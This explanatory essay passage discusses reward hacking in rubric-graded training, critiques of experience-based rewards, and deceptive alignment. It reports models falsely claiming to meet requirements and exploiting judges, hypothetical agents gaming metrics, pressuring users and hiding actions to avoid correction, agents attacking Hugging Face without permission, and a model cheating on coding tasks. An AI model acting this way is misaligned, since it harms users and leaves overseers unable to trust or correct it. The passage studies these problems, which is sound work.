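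In another experiment, some models learned to state in their answers that they had met the requirements. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), researchers searched for such claims and had a language model regrade the answers, with instructions not to reward a claim by itself. The mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, with biases towards long answers, flattery and answers that include claims of their own quality. Training can raise the score by raising any part of the sum, and once quality becomes hard to improve, the bias may be easier to raise.

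*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a test on 47 contract-analysis cases in which a system passed 68.1 per cent honestly and 100 per cent by exploiting its judge. It also warns against combining such results into one general law, because the studies use different tasks, graders and measures. In all of them, researchers detected the problem with a stronger or more careful judge, but developers training the most capable models may have no stronger judge to use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking such models with adversarial prompts, safety tests and human judgements not used in training.

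These experiments show that Barnett's proposed function can work well on answers people would normally write but become unreliable once training searches for answers that score highly. They don't show that graders lack ordinary moral knowledge, and GPT-4o-mini could probably explain why an answer should be accurate.

### Rewards from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose relying less on human judgement. They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience and get rewards from things they can measure in the world, such as profit, exam results, energy use or heart rate. A neural network would choose and combine these measures to suit the user's goal. The reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken if the user wanted to get fitter, or on exam results if the user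 wanted to learn Spanish.

The user would also report how satisfied she was, and the system would use her reports to adjust the combination of measures. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of independent learning. In a podcast, Silver applied this idea to the machine that covers the world with paperclips. He thought that once the paperclips began to distress people, the system would detect their distress and change its reward. He also said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take a lot of research.

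Steven Byrnes, who works on alignment for this kind of agent, argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that every reward in the proposal fails under strong optimisation. An agent could raise a user's step count by attaching her tracker to a paint shaker, her heart rate by forcing her to exercise, and her Spanish exam result by bribing the examiner. If the reward includes her reported satisfaction, the agent could pressure her into reporting more of it. Adjusting the mixture of rewards wouldn't help if every available mixture leads to something like this.

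Silver's reply to the paperclip problem depends on the feedback arriving in time and the agent not blocking it. Byrnes agrees that developers can usually correct a bad reward by switching the agent off, changing something and trying again. He expects this to keep working, and making money, until an agent can plan ways to avoid correction. An agent that expected its programmers to change its reward would then have a reason to hide what it was doing. He considers limiting the reward to short periods, such as fitness over the next hour, but this would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

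Byrnes's examples require an agent far more capable than any fitness app, and they don't show that every possible reward would fail. He believes a good one probably exists, because something in the human brain makes most people care about others for their own sake. Nobody knows how that part of the brain works, so we can't copy it yet. His criticism applies most strongly to the claim that user feedback solves the problem, since that feedback is another measurement the agent can influence.

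### Acting on values under pressure

Even a correct reward wouldn't guarantee that the system acquired the right goal. Byrnes gives the example of an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would respond strongly to it, but many people refuse to try it because they don't want to become addicted. They have learned goals that differ from what their brains reward. People usually approve of this refusal, but a programmer might not want an AI to learn to avoid something the reward was meant to encourage.

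Bensinger expected trouble with goals in particular, because failures tend to correct a machine's false beliefs but not its wrong goals. Another commenter replied that developers can correct goals in the same way. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, bad conduct lowers the score just as a factual mistake does. A model that had learned never to lie would lose points when people would approve of a lie, and so would learn the exceptions.

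That reply is convincing for conduct that the training covers and the grader marks correctly. Bensinger's answer was that a machine with an unrelated goal could also score well if it understood that pleasing its trainers would help it later. It would behave just like a machine with the intended values until the rewards changed. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes a related concern, that models might acquire a mix of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training but lead to catastrophe in unfamiliar situations.

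Asking a model about ethics can't show which kind of goal it has, because a model with either kind could give the same good answers. A better test is to offer the model a reward for doing something it has said is wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were in roughly that position, and some wrote that they had no permission for the attack and then took part in it.

Byrnes thinks a language model's kindness is some evidence of how it will behave, because the kindness comes from imitating people. He expects this evidence to weaken as models get more of their ability from reinforcement learning. But in a comment on his own post, he described the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model as a minor training fault that companies would correct very soon. More than a year later, METR caught OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its coding tasks.
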